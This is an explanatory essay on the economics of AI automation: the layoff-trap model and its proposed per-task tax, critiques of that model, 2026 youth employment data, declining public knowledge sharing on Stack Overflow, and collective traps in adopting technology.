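In a simpler version of the model, integration costs nothing, so each firm automates everything or nothing. Suppose there are two firms, and automating a task saves $30 but leads to $50 in lost sales, split equally between them. A firm that automates alone gains $5 a task, while the firm that holds out loses $25. If both automate, each is $20 a task worse off than if neither had, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. With the earlier figures of $70 and $35, both firms gain $35 a task by automating everything, so the game is a deadlock and only the workers lose.

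Very cheap AI could remove the commons problem for firms without helping the workers they lay off. If the savings grow and the lost sales don't, firms as a group will want full automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are more worried about AI that produces more per task than a person does. Firms have a further reason to adopt such AI because it can help them take customers from their rivals, but no firm gains customers if they all adopt it.

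### Why they propose a tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the problem an externality rather than a coordination failure. Even if each of the five firms were certain that the others would stop at 35%, it would gain by automating further, so a promise to stop wouldn't hold. An agreement among only four firms would also fall short, because they would count only four-fifths of the lost sales and choose 42%, while the fifth stayed at 63%. Firms cannot easily see how much their rivals have automated, and a firm that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its operations around AI may not be able to reverse course when the others retaliate.

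Their formulas give these results for the five firms:

| Policy | Share the firms automate | Share that is best for them jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Retraining doubles the income that displaced workers replace | 66% | 50% |
| Tax of $28 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

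A basic income raises sales by the same amount however much a firm automates, and a profits tax takes the same percentage of profit, so neither changes how much automation is most profitable. Retraining narrows the gap from 28 percentage points to 16, although automation rises slightly. The $28 tax charges a firm exactly what automating the next task would cost its rivals, as the tax on grazing animals did. But if the government keeps the money, each firm ends up worse off than if nobody had automated, by $3.70 per $100 of original wages.

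The March abstract said that "only" such a tax could work. By August it said that a tax could work, according to the version quoted in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* (Ganz, 2026), an essay that compares the trap to Marx's idea that competition coerces firms. The weaker wording is better because, in the model, a cap of 35% on automation or tradable permits to automate would achieve the same result, as quotas did on the pasture.

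A lower tax on labour would also help. According to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5% and software and equipment at 5%. That difference encourages even a firm with no competitors to automate too much, so it would be worth correcting even if the layoff trap doesn't exist.

Most of the taxes that American politicians and executives have proposed are less precisely targeted than the one in the model. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several, including Mark Cuban's charge on each token (the unit of text that AI models process) and Dario Amodei's 3% levy on revenue from the use of models. Such taxes would fall on a nurse who uses AI to write up notes as well as on a firm that uses it to replace nurses. The entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects that they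 would make foreign models more attractive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly think a tax in one country could push automation abroad, and they suggest international agreement or charges at the border.

### Where the lost wages go

When AI does a task for $30 that a worker was paid $100 to do, the AI supplier receives the $30 and the firm's owners keep $70, less whatever they pay others to integrate the system. Total income has not fallen. Firms that adopt AI lose sales only if the new recipients spend less of the money than the worker did, or spend it on different things.

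If owners in the model spent half of their profits on the five firms' products, the firms would automate 58% of their tasks instead of 63%, still far above the 35% that is best for them jointly. Owners may well spend less than that. In the calibration used by *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), an extra dollar of wealth from AI profits adds only about 1.6 cents to consumption. But people can also invest what they don't consume, and building a data centre creates sales and wages too. The trading firm Citadel argued in February that AI profits will be "reinvested, distributed, taxed, or spent" (Fortune, 2026). Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute adds that rising share prices, driven by hopes for AI, have already increased consumer spending.

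In *Alex Imas*, an Empiricrafting interview, the University of Chicago economist explains what it would take for automation to shrink the whole economy. Owners would have to spend a smaller share of their income than the workers they replaced, and at some point stop wanting more. Something would have to keep interest rates from falling far enough to turn the extra savings into investment. The central bank and the government would also have to fail to respond. Imas concludes that AI probably won't reduce growth.

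A more basic difficulty is that the model covers only one sector. If money that workers used to spend in restaurants now goes to builders of data centres, the restaurants lose and the builders gain. Layoffs in other sectors do reduce the modelled sector's sales, which is why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a single-sector model understates the problem, but the savings from those layoffs also become somebody's income. Their conclusion that owners and workers both lose may therefore hold within one sector but fail for the economy as a whole.

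Another common objection is that prices will fall. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht calls prices the "natural brake" on a spiral of layoffs, because people buy more when goods are cheaper. Albrecht wrote this in February about an imagined crisis described by the research firm Citrini, before *The AI Layoff Trap* appeared. In that paper's model, prices already fall as AI raises output, but customers spend no more money in total, so the firms' problem remains. Customers do get more for each dollar, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that they leave out this benefit because they measure losses in money.

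New jobs could reverse the result. If automation leads to better-paid work and total wages rise, each firm that automates brings customers to its rivals, and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, citing evidence that people who lose their jobs often earn less for years. But sales depend on everyone's income, including what people earn in the new jobs, so the losses of displaced workers don't show whether total wages will rise or fall. The argument for an externality is sound, but the size of the externality is unknown, and it could even be a benefit.

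### A version with two stable outcomes

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, treat the layoff trap as a special case and show that firms can instead face a coordination problem. In their model, a firm that keeps a full team earns more from each extra customer, for instance by checking or customising its work. Keeping the team therefore pays in a large market but may not in a small one.

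In one of the paper's examples, a full team costs $100 and AI could save $37.50 of that. If all the other firms keep their teams, the market is worth $261 for every $100 of payroll. A full team earns 15 cents more than an automated one on each dollar of that market, or about $39.15, so keeping the team is better by $1.65. If all the others automate, the market shrinks to about $238 and the full team's extra earnings fall to $35.70, so automating is better by about $1.80. Keeping the team is the better choice only when more than about 52% of firms keep theirs.

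A temporary subsidy could therefore be enough to move the firms to the better outcome, but only within a narrow range. With these figures, AI has to replace between 36% and 39% of each team. Below that, firms keep their teams anyway, and above it, automating is dominant, as in the layoff trap. The range narrows further if wages fall as jobs disappear. Banerjee and Wang chose the values to illustrate the model, so nobody knows whether any real industry is in the range.

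*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes a related loop in which lost wages reduce other firms' sales, and the pressure on profits leads those firms to adopt AI faster. *The AI Layoff Trap* has no such loop, because a fall in sales doesn't change how much a firm wants to automate in its model.

### What the 2026 job figures show

In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, compared with 16% in their earlier estimate (Fortune, 2026). They did not find widespread displacement, and in April the Yale Budget Lab had found mostly "stability" in the labour market as a whole (Fortune, 2026). The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had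 not noticeably fallen. In November a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These figures could have several causes. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, notes that the decline for young Americans began surprisingly early, when AI models could do little. It mentions rising interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work as other possible factors. A 19% gap between two groups also doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared, because employment in the comparison group may have grown.

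The figures so far don't support predictions of sudden mass layoffs. In February Jack Dorsey laid off nearly half the staff of the payments company Block and predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. In *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible*, Sahm (2026) replied that Block was not representative of American businesses. Sahm's view looks more accurate so far, though Dorsey's prediction has a few months left to run.

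Even a large fall in employment would not show that firms were in the layoff trap, because firms would also cut jobs if automation benefited them all. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the distinctive sign would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs. Their model also predicts more automation in industries with many small firms than in similar industries with a few large ones. None of the three employment studies tests either prediction. If total employment has hardly changed, the loss of customers is probably still too small to detect, and the model is a warning about what could happen later.

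The decline in junior jobs may point to a different shared problem. Furman (2026), a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, discusses its staff in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. Given a choice between 20 of them and today's AI systems, Furman would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. People learn a profession by doing such junior work. An employer pays to train a beginner, but a rival may later hire that person. If every employer leaves the training to others, they may all run short of experienced staff.

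### Knowledge that nobody replenishes

Something similar may be happening to the public knowledge that AI systems learned from. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, each answer stays online for everyone. A programmer who asks an AI system instead usually gets a faster reply but leaves nothing for others to read.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. The quality of posts did not change significantly, and experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, so the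 site was losing more than simple or repeated questions. The decline has continued, and the news site DevClass counted fewer than 4,000 new questions in December 2025, 78% fewer than a year earlier. Stack Overflow had been shrinking before ChatGPT, so AI is not the only cause.

Reading an answer doesn't use it up, so the answers are a public good, although people often describe the problem as depleting a commons. The danger is that the answers go out of date because too few people add new ones. How much this matters depends on whether AI still needs them. Current models can read a program's code and test their own solutions. AI companies can also learn from private conversations with users, in which case the knowledge would survive as each company's property.

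Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, has a related problem with funding. In January 2026 Adam Wathan, creator of the web-design tool Tailwind CSS, said that traffic to its online manual had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, although the tool was more popular than ever. The manual was where users learned about the company's paid products, and revenue had fallen by about 80%. AI systems can use the tool on a programmer's behalf without the programmer opening the manual.

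The time of the people who maintain such software is a true common-pool resource, because an hour spent on one report is not available for another. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, ended its cash rewards for reporting security flaws after people sent in many worthless reports written with AI. Each sender risked almost nothing for a chance at a reward, while the maintainers had to read every report. Ending the rewards reduced the incentive to send bad reports, but it also removed a reason to look for real flaws.

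### Products people would give up together

People may also use a product mainly because others do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much each student would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked about a plan in which the other students at their university would give it up too. Some of the choices could be carried out with real money, so students had a reason to answer truthfully.

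On average, students wanted $59 to quit TikTok and $47 to quit Instagram while others stayed. Yet they would have paid $28 for everyone, including them, to quit TikTok, and $10 for everyone to quit Instagram. An ordinary estimate of the apps' value would have counted the $59 and $47 as benefits and missed the harm of being left out. We can't tell from these averages whether the students were in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. That depends on whether each student would want to go back to the app after the others had quit.

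Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) applied similar methods to AI in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*. They measured how much parents would pay for their teenagers to have unrestricted AI tools for schoolwork. Parents were willing to pay over 60% more when other teenagers' use put pressure on them. Information about possible harm to learning lowered parents' opinion of the tools and increased their support for banning AI in schools, but it didn't reduce what they would pay for their own child.

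People behave this way when they dislike a competition but don't want to lose it. The result is weaker evidence of a trap than the social media experiment, because people can support a ban in a survey without giving anything up. It also concerns tools for children's schoolwork, whereas many adults use AI because it saves them time. An adult who would happily use AI even if nobody else did, and who doesn't mind others using it, is not in a trap.

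### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues much more broadly that competition will push institutions to replace people with AI, because the ones that refuse will fall behind. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives both a reason to serve people's interests. If AI can fill those roles, that reason weakens, and people could lose most of their influence over society without any AI system seizing power.

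The institutions are in a prisoner's dilemma only if each would gain by replacing people even when its rivals all keep theirs. If replacing people benefits an institution only once its rivals have started, they are in a stag hunt, and a credible assurance that the others will hold back could stop them. Selection can also drive the process, as it did for Alexander's rats, if institutions with fewer people grow faster. Either way, this is a collective action problem only if those who run the institutions value what is lost. If they don't mind the public losing influence, they are in a deadlock, and the people harmed are not players in the game.

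*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) gives one reason why firms' owners might want less automation. In its model, automation increases inequality and with it the risk that workers revolt. Each firm ignores its own small contribution to that risk, so firms automate more than owners as a group would like. A state acting for the owners can limit automation, share the gains with workers or repress them. It prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or the economy has very little capital, and repression allows still more automation. A state can therefore solve the owners' collective action problem at the workers' expense. If the country starts as a democracy, further automation also makes owners more willing to back a coup.
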